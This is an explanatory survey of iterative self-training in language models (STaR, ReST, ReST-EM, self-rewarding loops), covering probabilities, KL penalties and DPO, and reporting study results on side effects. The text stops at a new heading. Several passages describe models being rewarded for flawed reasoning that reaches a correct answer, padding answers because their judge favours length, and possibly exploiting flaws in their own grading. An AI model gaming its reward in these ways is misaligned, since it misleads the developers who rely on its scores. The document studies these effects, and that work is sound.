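# Side Effects of Iterative Self-Training in Language Models

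## What self-training is, and what counts as a side effect

Iterative self-training improves a language model by repeatedly training it on its own outputs. In each round, the model produces a batch of text and trains on the higher-scoring outputs, and the updated model produces the next batch. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons researchers turned to the method. Expert-written examples are expensive, and human corrections may carry little information once a model is as good as the people correcting it. The paper defines self-improvement as a loop that runs without continuing human annotation and in which each round builds on the last. "Self" is used loosely, since a second model may grade the answers or a program may check them, as long as nobody has to step in once the loop is running.

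The score in such a loop measures only the target, such as the share of maths problems the model answers correctly. But every round changes the weights (the billions of adjustable numbers inside the network), and all of the model's abilities depend on them. A side effect is a change, good or bad, in an ability or behaviour that the score does not measure.

### Probabilities, rewards and distance

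Given a prompt and the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so for each prompt x, the model defines a distribution P(y | x) over all possible answers y. Asking the model a question means drawing one answer at random from this distribution, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, they have 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, and 67% and 33% at temperature 2.

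Training changes a language model's output distribution in stages. The model first learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers then make it useful through further training, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides into three stages. Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts paired with good answers and raises the probability of those answers. Preference fine-tuning uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt with one marked better. The newest stage is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. In reinforcement learning generally, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The reward may come from a checker (a program or answer key that marks an answer right or wrong), a separate reward model trained on human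 preferences, or a self-judge, which is the model being trained or a copy of it.

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its pass@1 on that problem is p, and its pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Benchmark scores average these values over many problems, so two models with the same pass@1 can differ in pass@k. Suppose a benchmark has two problems. One model solves each of them half the time, and another always solves the first problem and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but pass@10 is 99.9% for the first model and 50% for the second.

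The last definition is a distance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL(P ‖ P₀) = Σ P(y) · log [ P(y) / P₀(y) ], summed over all answers y.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The original model P₀ gives each 50%, and after training, P gives them 90% and 10%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), or about 0.37. Swapping the roles of the two models gives 0.51, so the order matters. Reinforcement learning commonly maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence, where the constant β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model near its starting point. The penalty limits how far the model moves but not in which direction, so the divergence would also be 0.37 if the model had moved to 10% and 90%, favouring the other answer.

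### The loop and its variants

Every self-training loop repeats the same four steps:

1. Sample: the current model writes one or more answers to each problem.
2. Score: a checker, a reward model or a self-judge gives each answer a number.
3. Select or weight: the loop keeps the best answers, pairs good ones with bad ones, or gives each answer a weight according to its score.
4. Update: training adjusts the weights of the network, and the next round begins.

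The last two steps have a common mathematical form. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) uses it to compare dozens of methods. In this form, a number called the gradient coefficient determines how strongly each update raises or lowers the probability of an answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the coefficient is 1 for every answer in the data. When a model trains on its own correct answers, it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, it is the reward minus β · log [ P(y | x) / P₀(y | x) ], so the coefficient is smaller for an answer that has already become much more likely than it was under P₀.

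Two further choices matter for side effects. The first is whether the loop samples new answers from the current model (on-policy data) or samples once and reuses that batch as the model changes. The second is whether each round starts its update from the original model (resetting) or from the previous round's model (accumulating). Resetting discards any damage earlier updates did to the weights, but the data for round three still come from the round-two model and reflect its habits.

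What separates the families of loop is mainly who supplies the problems and who supplies the score.

| Loop | Who supplies the problems | Who supplies the score |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the model's own selected answers (STaR, ReST) | People, as a fixed set | An answer key, a test program or a separate reward model |
| Self-rewarding | People, sometimes with extra prompts that a model writes | The model itself, as self-judge |
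| Self-play on problems the model invents | The model | Usually a program; sometimes agreement among the model's own answers |
| Training from human feedback, for comparison | People, often users of the product | A reward model trained on human rankings |

From the first row to the third, people supply less and the model supplies more. This changes what can go wrong with the score, but not how much of the model the score covers.

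### Abilities as a list of scores

It helps to describe a model's abilities as a list of numbers rather than judge the model as better or worse overall. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) formalizes this with K scores, each between 0 and 1. Each training step adds a change to every score, and the size of each change depends on the state of the model and the setting. Lin calls it a "hidden regression" when the target score rises while an ability the developer wanted to protect falls by more than a set tolerance.

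Lin gives the example of a coding model whose trainer samples 16 candidate solutions per problem, up from 4, and keeps the good ones. Pass@1 rises by 6 points, but the diversity of solutions falls by 4 and accuracy on hard cases falls by 1. If the scores started at 0.50, 0.60 and 0.20, one round would take them to 0.56, 0.56 and 0.19. Someone tracking only pass@1 would see a success and run another round. After five rounds with the same changes, the scores would be 0.80, 0.40 and 0.15.

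Lin proves that if each accepted round reduces a protected ability by μ on average, T rounds reduce it by μT on average. This is true but nearly restates the premise. The more important question is whether μ is positive in a real loop, and Lin's experiments leave that mostly open. They use only pass@1 to guide training. A later test evaluates the trained models on C++ programming problems, but it leaves out the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, so it can't show how training changed performance. On prompts in languages other than English, every model scored about zero, so a decline could not have shown up.

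The example also shows why the choice of baseline matters. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), a study of what models lose when trained on human feedback, compares each trained model with the model before that stage of training. Comparing each round only with the previous one would make a gradual decline easier to miss, because a one-point fall in hard-case accuracy can be mistaken for noise in each of five rounds, even though the total loss is five points.

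A side effect is different from collapse, which is a sharp fall in the target itself during continued training. In one of Lin's runs, pass@1 on programming problems climbed from 25% to 81% in 50 training steps and was near zero by step 200. Developers can see collapse in their own score, but they need separate tests to detect side effects, and the test depends on the kind of change. Answers may grow narrower, with probability concentrated on a few solutions, so that pass@k falls or stalls while pass@1 rises. The model may forget, losing skill at tasks outside the training set. It may lose calibration, the match between how confident it is and how often it is right. Its behaviour may also shift, so that it refuses fewer harmful requests or picks up habits of length, tone or flattery that nobody asked for.

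### Why one score gives no protection to what it omits

The gradient coefficient explains most of how side effects arise. Suppose a model writes two correct solutions to a problem, and only one flags a doubtful step. A checker gives both a 1, so the reward reinforces both equally and does nothing to preserve the habit of flagging doubt. If solutions that don't flag doubt happen to be correct slightly more often, selection will favour them, and the habit will fade even though nobody penalised it.

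A stronger claim is that optimising an incomplete score must eventually do harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but a machine's reward covers only J of them (J < L). More of any attribute is always better for the person, but a constraint limits which combinations are possible, and increasing any attribute uses up more of what the constraint allows. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The machine raises its reward as high as the constraint permits.

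Under these assumptions, if the process settles at some final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and gain reward, so the process would not have settled.

Their second theorem gives the conditions under which this is ruinous. For any level of true utility, however low, and for any incomplete reward and any attribute it omits, fully optimising the reward leaves the person at or below that level if the attribute's floor is low enough. This holds exactly when, for every utility level, the possible states that reach at least that level form a compact set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Under some mild further conditions, diminishing returns on each attribute, relative to its cost,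 are enough to ensure this.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommendation system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, their squares may total at most 100, and the reward covers only revenue and engagement. If the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, its true utility is 16. Shifting effort toward the rewarded pair helps at first, and utility reaches its maximum of 20 at 5, 5, 5 and 5. The reward is then only 10 and can still rise, so optimisation continues. If no attribute can fall below zero, it stops at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where the reward has risen to 14.1 and utility has fallen to 14.1, lower than at the start. Optimising the same reward can therefore raise both reward and true utility early on and still cause harm later.

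The paper also offers two remedies. The first is to hold the omitted attributes fixed, which is hard when nobody has a list of them. The second is to stop at intervals and change the reward to cover whatever now matters most, and the gap between two rounds of self-training is an obvious time to do this. But the guarantee for the second remedy requires a machine that changes things slowly and lowers an omitted attribute only when doing so raises the reward. If the machine might lower omitted attributes without raising the reward, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately.

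### Where the theorem stops and measurement begins

The theorem depends on competition for a fixed budget, and a language model may not have reached the limit of one. Its abilities share weights, so an update that improves one skill may also improve others that rely on the same weights. Real loops also stop long before the reward reaches its maximum. The argument is therefore a reason to look for damage, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much there will be.

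Evidence for both outcomes is older than most self-training loops. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 on human feedback to produce InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that scores fell on several public benchmarks, among them reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They called this an "alignment tax", a cost in other abilities that comes with training a model to do what people want. Mixing in updates on the original pretraining text greatly reduced it. Yet InstructGPT also got better at following instructions about computer code, and sometimes in other languages, although such instructions were very rare in its fine-tuning data. An earlier paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), had already written of "taxes/bonuses", because a prompt asking for helpful, honest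 and harmless behaviour made small models worse at coding tests and large ones better. (That was the effect of a prompt, with no training involved.)

Models often improve on some tests while getting worse on others. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), increasing the strength of alignment on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, raised its score on a truthfulness test from 56.4 to 61.1 but lowered its score on grade-school maths from 82.2 to 65.5. The same change lowered the maths score of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B by only about two points. *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reports that one model improved on some tests of knowledge and truthfulness it had not trained for but got worse at maths.

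The gain on the target poorly predicts the size of the loss elsewhere. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on human preference pairs about harmlessness. With the full dataset, the model's accuracy at ranking the preferred answer higher rose by 8.7 points, and its average over five general benchmarks fell by 5.4. With a random twentieth of the data, accuracy rose by 7.0 points and the benchmark average fell by 1.1. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) also finds that, across four models, interventions with similar effects on the intended value changed the other values the models express in markedly different ways.

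Kim and colleagues' model lost more than five points after training on a fixed set of human preferences, without repeated rounds. A similar loss after three rounds of self-training would therefore not show that the repetition caused it. To show that, researchers would need to compare the self-trained model with one that had the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning, or the same reward in a single round.

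## Training on the model's own correct answers

The simplest self-training loops need only a set of problems and an answer key. They train the model on its own attempts that reach the right answer. They check only the final answer, so they can also train the model on solutions with faulty reasoning.

### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR* (short for "Self-Taught Reasoner"), applied this loop to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. Each round has four steps:

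1. The model receives a problem, preceded by a few worked examples, and writes a rationale (its reasoning in words) followed by an answer.
2. If the answer matches the key, the rationale and answer go into the training set.
3. If the answer is wrong, the model receives the problem again with the correct answer as a hint. A rationale that now ends in the correct answer also goes into the training set, but without the hint, as if the model had found it unaided.
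4. Fine-tuning starts from the original GPT-J and uses the whole training set. The resulting model begins the next round.

Without the third step, the loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems, because a problem it never solves adds nothing to the training set. Zelikman and colleagues repeated the rounds until accuracy levelled off.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday life, GPT-J scored 36.6% when prompted with worked examples and 60.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the answers alone. STaR raised its score to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. A fine-tuned GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0%. On addition of numbers with up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without any working. School maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark were still hard for such a small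 model, which reached only 10.7% with STaR, compared with 5.8% after fine-tuning on answers.

The paper also has some early evidence on side effects. Twenty crowdworkers ranked rationales for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after STaR, and they were 30% more likely to rank the STaR version higher. Accuracy could not show this improvement, since both answers were already correct. But some rationales were circular, claiming that the answer must have a certain property and that one option has it, so that option is correct. The style of the rationales also drifted further from the originals when the researchers left the worked examples out of the prompt in later rounds. They did not test calibration, but later researchers measured STaR's effect on it.

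### Rising thresholds and single rounds

Many tasks have no answer key. In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) used a reward model to score outputs instead, and tested the loop on machine translation. In the "Grow" step, the model translates each source sentence many times, and its translations are added to the original human ones. In the "Improve" step, the model trains only on translations that score above a threshold. Because sampling takes a lot of compute, each Grow step is followed by several Improve steps that reuse the same batch with rising thresholds, such as 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each higher threshold leaves less data, though it scores better, and models quickly overfit small datasets (they learn the examples rather than the skill). To limit this, each Improve step continues from the previous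 model and makes smaller adjustments to the weights.

With ReST, the average reward for German-to-English translation rose from 70.9 to 77.8 after one Grow step and four Improve steps, and to 83.1 after a second Grow step and three more Improve steps. Gulcehre and colleagues also tracked BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation and was not used in training. BLEU did not change under ReST, but it fell by nearly 8 points under a standard reinforcement learning method that samples continually as it trains.

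Human raters preferred every version of ReST to the starting model, but they rated the version with one Grow step highest, even though further Grow steps kept raising the reward. Gulcehre and colleagues found that the reward model became less reliable as the translations moved away from those of the starting model. The lower ratings came from this flaw in the reward, and repeating the Grow step increased its effect.

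A single round of self-training is a useful baseline for judging the effects of repeating it. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) ran one round on Meta's LLaMA models and called it rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They first trained each model on human solutions to GSM8K problems, then had it attempt every training problem 100 times. They discarded attempts with wrong answers or faulty arithmetic, kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, and fine-tuned the pretrained model on these and the human solutions.

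Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7% for the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and from 43.0% to 49.1% for the 13-billion model. The 33-billion model did not improve (54.6% before, 54.5% after). It had solved the training problems more often than the smallest model (89 correct attempts in 100, compared with 53) but produced fewer distinct solutions per problem (2.8, compared with 5.3). Putting the duplicates back in made little difference to accuracy, so the gains depended on the number of distinct solutions.

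When Yuan and colleagues pooled solutions from several models, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on them reached 49.3% accuracy. On new problems, models trained on the pooled set also produced more distinct correct calculations than models trained only on human solutions. Training on model-written answers can therefore increase variety, at least when the answers are selected for variety and come from several models.

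### ReST-EM and the reasoning behind it

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, simplified ReST for tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, and applied it over several rounds to Google's PaLM 2 models. Their version, ReST-EM, maximises

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) · log P_θ(y | x) ].

Here θ stands for the weights, the reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and E is the average over training problems x and answers y that the previous round's model produced. Because r is 0 or 1, this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers.

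The "EM" stands for expectation–maximisation, a method for improving a quantity that is too large to compute directly. In this case the quantity is the probability that the model answers correctly, which is a sum over every possible correct text. The method works on a lower bound instead. For any distribution q that gives all its probability to correct answers,

log P_θ(correct | x) ≥ −KL(q ‖ P_θ).

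The expectation step holds the model fixed and chooses the q closest to it, which is the model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. The maximisation step then adjusts the weights to bring the model closer to q. If both steps were exact, neither could lower the bound. But this guarantee covers only the training problems, not the model's other abilities.

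Suppose a model gives one correct solution a probability of 30%, a second correct solution 10%, and wrong answers 60%. Then q gives the two correct solutions 75% and 25%. The first is still three times as likely as the second, so filtering for correctness, in its ideal form, doesn't make the more common solution more likely relative to the other.

Practical choices can break this balance. Singh and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which exaggerates differences in probability. If the two solutions diverge at a single token, a ratio of 3 to 1 in the model becomes about 4.8 to 1 in the training data. If the next model reproduces that ratio, the second round's data will have it at about 9.4 to 1. (Later experiments on several loops did find a loss of variety.)

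### One round on three problems

A model might solve an easy problem on 75% of attempts, a medium one on 25% and a hard one on 1%. With 32 attempts at each, the expected numbers of correct solutions are 24, 8 and 0.32. The hard problem has only a 27.5% chance of supplying any training examples. If it supplies none, solutions to the easy problem make up three quarters of the data. ReST-EM keeps at most 10 solutions per problem, which changes the counts to 10, 8 and 0 and cuts the easy problem's share to 56%.

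Now suppose that training on the first two problems raises the success rate on the hard one to 5%. In the second round, the chance of at least one correct solution to it is 81%. Taking three times as many samples from the original model would give only 62%. The argument for repeating the loop is that skills learned on easier problems can help the model solve harder ones.

Singh and colleagues tested that argument on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-L, their largest model, in a single round on three times the usual number of solutions, and it scored 40.3%. It scored 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. Three rounds therefore gained 1.6 points over a single round with the same sampling budget, which is a small gain for an experiment with no repeat runs. In another of their tests, training on 4,000 questions gave slightly worse results than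 training on 2,000, which they attributed to chance variation.

STaR, by contrast, makes one attempt at each of the three problems, so the medium and hard ones would probably both go to the hint step and enter the training set with rationales the model wrote after being given the answer. The four methods compare as follows.

| Method | Attempts per problem | What goes into training | Hints | Where each round's training starts |
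|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | One, taking the likeliest token each time | Rationales that end in the right answer | Yes | Original model |
| ReST | Many, sampled | Outputs above a rising score threshold, plus human data | No | Previous model |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 100, sampled | One correct solution per distinct list of equations, plus human data | No | Pretrained model (single round) |
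| ReST-EM | 32 or 64, sampled | Up to 10 correct solutions | No | Original model |

### Attempts, hints and caps

STaR uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and so gives one answer per problem. Zelikman and colleagues tried replacing hints with sampling at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, but the resulting models were consistently worse than those trained with neither hints nor sampling. On arithmetic problems, the written working degenerated into nonsense. With more attempts at a problem, a model is more likely to reach the right answer by luck despite bad reasoning. For example, ten random guesses on a five-option question have an 89% chance of including the correct option.

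Yuan et al. and Singh et al. both sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and got gains. Their models were stronger than GPT-J, and Yuan et al. also filtered out faulty arithmetic. The studies differ in too many other ways to show which temperature is better in general.

Hints raised STaR's score by 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA but only 0.6 on GSM8K. A model that already has the answer can also write plausible reasoning that leads to it without solving the problem, and training then teaches the model to produce such reasoning when it has no hint. Singh and colleagues left hints out because, in preliminary experiments, hints substantially increased the number of solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning. In *AdaSTaR*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) turned hints off for maths because hints made performance noticeably worse.

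The problem persists without hints. Koh and colleagues changed the loop to favour harder problems and used GPT-4o to check a sample of the correct answers for flawed reasoning. Such flaws were about 9% more common than with random selection, on average over four datasets. In one example, a mailman has 24 pieces of junk mail for a block of 6 houses. The model's solution was based on 6 blocks instead of 6 houses, but the checker marks it correct because dividing 24 by 6 still gives the right answer of 4 per house.

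To reduce the imbalance between easy and hard problems in the training data, Singh and colleagues kept at most 10 solutions per problem, out of 32 sampled for maths and 64 for code. In ten rounds of STaR on science questions, Koh and colleagues found that the hardest questions entered training once or twice and the easiest 10 to 13 times. Across six datasets, 91% of the problems in the most-trained quarter were still in that quarter three rounds later.

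There is less evidence that a cap helps much. Koh and colleagues ran ReST-EM with a smaller budget, keeping at most 3 of 11 solutions, and it scored about the same as STaR on the science questions (70.8% and 71.6%). The methods also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cap. A cap also can't help with problems the model never solves. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*, had Qwen2.5-7B attempt several thousand medical exam questions 10 times each, and more than 500 questions got no correct answer. Their remedy is to find failed attempts that reach the right answer partway through but then move away from it, cut each one off where that answer appears, and ask the model for its final answer.

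The choice of correct solutions also affects accuracy and answer length. When Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on correct solutions with many repetitive steps, its answers were less accurate and more long-winded than when they trained it on randomly chosen correct solutions. Training on the shortest solutions made its answers shorter but also less accurate.

### Resetting or accumulating

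STaR and ReST-EM restart from the base model in each round of training, while ReST continues from the previous round's model. Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches by training the smaller PaLM 2-S\* model on APPS, a set of introductory programming problems. The resulting models did about equally well on APPS, but the one retrained from the base model each round did substantially better on HumanEval, a coding benchmark not used for training.

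In experiments with three model families, Koh and colleagues found that switching STaR from resetting to accumulating raised average accuracy on the target tasks from 73.6% to 79.0% and reduced training computation by 16%. Much of that accuracy gain came from one causal reasoning benchmark, where accuracy rose from 53.4% to 94.2%. On the other five benchmarks in their main comparison, the gains ranged from 0.5 to 3.8 points. They ran each experiment once and tested each model only on the benchmark that matched its training data. Because they didn't test for the kind of loss that Singh and colleagues found on HumanEval, the two sets of results don't conflict.

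Resetting need not sacrifice much target performance either. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) improved a model by self-training without any reward, then trained a fresh copy of the starting model on the improved model's outputs. The copy scored 0.125 points below the improved model on pass@1, with an uncertainty interval from 1.85 points below to 1.6 above. A control trained on the starting model's outputs scored about 24 points below the copy, so in that experiment training on the data alone could transfer nearly all of the advantage. This evidence is indirect for STaR and ReST-EM, which filter by correctness, but it suggests that accumulating updates helped in Koh and colleagues' runs partly because those models had received more training in total, while a reset model has only the current round's updates.

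If gains can pass through the data, bad habits presumably can too, and resetting would not remove them.

### What ReST-EM did to other abilities

Singh and colleagues were among the first to test a self-training loop directly for side effects. They trained PaLM 2 models separately on 7,500 MATH problems and 2,342 APPS problems, then compared them with the original models on tasks outside the training set.

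Accuracy on MATH rose by about 6 points for both the smaller and the larger model, with smaller gains after the first round. Accuracy on GSM8K also improved, although the self-training loop did not include it. There were gains on problems of every difficulty, and they were largest on those the original model had solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

Coding scores improved in the first round but fell on both APPS and HumanEval in the second, while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has about a third as many training problems as MATH. Each round started from the original weights, so the drop can't be damage carried over in the weights from the first round. It came through the new training data or from chance variation between runs. Because APPS was the training target, a developer checking APPS problems held back from training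 would have seen the drop and known to stop.

The test of wider abilities was Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average person. Neither self-trained model did much worse than the original on any task. When prompted to reason step by step, the MATH-trained model beat the original overall, and the APPS-trained model beat it slightly. All three performed similarly when prompted to answer directly.

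They also checked whether the model's answers had become narrower. Pass@k for PaLM 2-L was higher after training at every k they tested, with the largest gain usually at k = 1. Taking the most common answer out of 64 attempts gave 48.8% on MATH, up from 44.0% for the original model. The gap between pass@1 and pass@k shrank somewhat because pass@1 rose faster, but the model was no worse at finding solutions in repeated attempts.

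Another comparison helps separate the effects of self-training from those of fine-tuning in general. Singh and colleagues took the roughly 5,000 MATH questions for which the model had found a correct solution, then trained one copy of the model on a single human solution per question and another on a single model-written solution. The copy trained on model-written solutions did better on MATH. They suggest that this is because model-written solutions are closer to what the model would produce anyway. If so, training on such solutions may also disturb other abilities less, but Singh and colleagues didn't run the off-target tests on these two copies.

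These 2023 results all come from one model family, on models now several generations old, and a different starting model can change the outcome. Koh and colleagues couldn't get any STaR-style loop to improve Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, while Qwen 2.5 3B improved. Zhong and colleagues also report that repeated self-training on medical questions can end in collapse. The off-target tests in *Beyond Human Data* found no major losses, but they cover only problem-solving, not calibration, refusals or tone.

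The small number of rounds is also a serious limit, because losses too small to notice after three rounds can add up over twenty. Some loops run that long; in Koh and colleagues' experiments, STaR took 25 rounds to reach its best score on CommonsenseQA.

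## Letting the model grade its own answers

STaR and its relatives need an answer key or some other outside score, and no program can check whether a letter of condolence is any good. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the model grade its own answers instead. (This is a different group from the Yuan and colleagues who studied rejection-sampling fine-tuning.)

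### The self-rewarding loop

The starting point was Llama 2 70B, a pretrained Meta model with 70 billion weights. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned it on seed data from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations. One part of the seed data was 3,200 prompts with good answers. The other was 1,630 examples of grading. Open Assistant contains human rankings of answers but no written grades, so a model trained on the first part wrote the grades, and the researchers kept those that put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. The resulting model, M1, then entered the loop:

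1. A separate, fixed model (Llama 2-Chat 70B) writes new prompts, with eight existing ones as examples.
2. M1 writes four answers to each prompt.
3. M1 grades each answer out of five, with a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Grades vary from one sample to the next, so M1 grades every answer three times and the loop takes the average.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest grades become a preference pair. If their grades are equal, the loop drops the prompt.
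5. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains M1 on the pairs. The result is M2, which begins the next round.

M1 supplied 3,964 pairs and M2 supplied 6,942. M3 starts from M2, so updates accumulate. The losing answers were important, because the model didn't improve when Yuan and colleagues trained it only on high-graded answers, much as ReST does.

The loop also used an outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, to determine when to stop. Every 200 training steps, Claude 2 compared the latest answers with the previous ones.

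### The preference loss

DPO adjusts the weights to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = −E[ log σ( β · log [ P(y_w | x) / P_ref(y_w | x) ] − β · log [ P(y_l | x) / P_ref(y_l | x) ] ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the winning answer and y_l is the losing one. P is the model in training, and P_ref is a frozen copy from the start of the round. Each logarithm measures how much more likely an answer has become during the round. σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, which acts as the model's estimated probability that the winner is better. E is the average over all pairs. As in the KL penalty, a larger β keeps the model closer to P_ref.

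Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.1. At the start of a round, P equals P_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, the loss falls to 0.626. It falls to the same value if the winner's probability halves and the loser's drops to an eighth, because the loss depends only on how much the winner's probability changes relative to the loser's. The lost probability then goes to answers outside the pair, which nobody has graded. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) saw the probabilities of winners and losers fall together under a variant of this loss.

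Repeating DPO can also move the model further and further from the original, because the penalty limits only the change within each round. In theory, a round with reward r multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the next round uses the new model as P_ref and the reward stays the same, the multiplication happens again. Three rounds at β = 0.1 then have the same effect as one round at β = 0.033.

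### Results of the first experiment

Yuan and colleagues tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 everyday prompts. GPT-4 compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model wins.

| Model | Win rate | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (seed data only) | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| M2 | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
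| M3 | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The paper calls these three iterations, but M1 had only ordinary fine-tuning, so two rounds of self-training roughly doubled the win rate. (The paper gives no unit for length. AlpacaEval normally counts characters.)

The model's agreement with human rankings, meaning the share of answer pairs that its grades put in the same order as people did, rose by 3 points even though the loop added no new grading examples. Yuan and colleagues attribute this useful side effect to better instruction-following in general. The seed grading examples had raised agreement far more, from 65.1% to 78.7%. The win rate didn't improve on mathematics and logical reasoning, and four of five general benchmark scores fell between M1 and M3.

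### How a small bias compounds

The clearest unintended change was length. M3's answers were 2.3 times as long as M1's, though no instruction asked for longer ones.

Even a judge with only a slight preference for long answers can make a model's answers much longer over repeated rounds of training. Suppose the lengths of a model's answers have a standard deviation of 40% of their average, and grades have a correlation of 0.2 with length. The best-graded of four answers will then be about 8% longer than average. If the next model matches the length of those best-graded answers and keeps the same relative spread, its own best-graded answers will be 8% longer again. Answers grow by 27% in three rounds and 120% in ten, even though the judge's bias never changes.

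The answers from Yuan and colleagues' model lengthened much faster than that, by 42% in one round and 64% in the next. One likely reason is that DPO also pushes the model away from the short losing answers, so its answers can end up longer than the winning ones. Some of the extra length may have improved the answers, since M1's were fairly short and the grading instructions give points for coverage. Only the fifth point requires an answer to leave out extraneous material.

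Answers can grow longer even when the model doesn't grade itself. Shen and colleagues ranked answers with PairRM, a separate reward model. Mistral-7B's answers averaged 1,623 characters after one round of training on answers from an existing dataset, and 2,198 after one round on its own answers, with the same prompts and ranker. The problem worsened over repeated rounds, although those runs also involved more training steps. Shen and colleagues point out that a reward model has trouble ranking a model's own answers because they are so similar (preferred and rejected answers had a similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.64 in the dataset). When two answers have nearly the same content, length is one of the few remaining differences that a reward model can favor.

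Self-grading doesn't always make answers longer. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran the self-rewarding loop on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Meta had already trained this model to follow instructions, and its answers averaged 1,899 characters. In the first round they dropped pairs whose winner exceeded 2,500 characters, but they made no other adjustment for length when choosing pairs until the fourth round. Average length stayed between 1,940 and 1,983 characters for three rounds. Much of the growth in the original experiment may therefore have come from starting with a model that had seen only a few thousand examples of good answers.

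### Shared bias in the win rate

If GPT-4 also favors long answers, padding will raise a model's benchmark score. AlpacaEval also has a length-controlled win rate, which can differ greatly from the raw one. M3's raw win rate of 20.44% was higher than that of one version of GPT-4 (15.8%) and Claude 2 (17.2%). Those two models wrote answers of about 1,100 characters, and Shen and colleagues list their length-controlled win rates as 30.2% for GPT-4 and 28.2% for Claude 2.

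Wu and colleagues show the effect within a single model. In the fourth round of self-rewarding, they varied how strongly the choice of pairs favoured short answers. Going from no length control to a strong setting cut the average answer from 2,063 characters to 1,806. It also lowered the raw win rate from 36.1% to 32.0% but raised the length-controlled rate from 34.7% to 35.8%, so choosing by raw win rate would have favoured the wordier model.

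Yuan and colleagues checked their results by comparing answers to 50 prompts themselves in a blind test. Later models beat the fine-tuned baseline by wider margins, so it's unlikely that the gains existed only in GPT-4's judgments. But length may still have influenced the results, since people can favour long answers too.

Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary, since they tested only one setting and did no safety evaluation. They note that longer answers may account for part of the gain, and they leave open whether the model was exploiting flaws in its own grading. They expect the improvement to level off.

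### Training the judge as well

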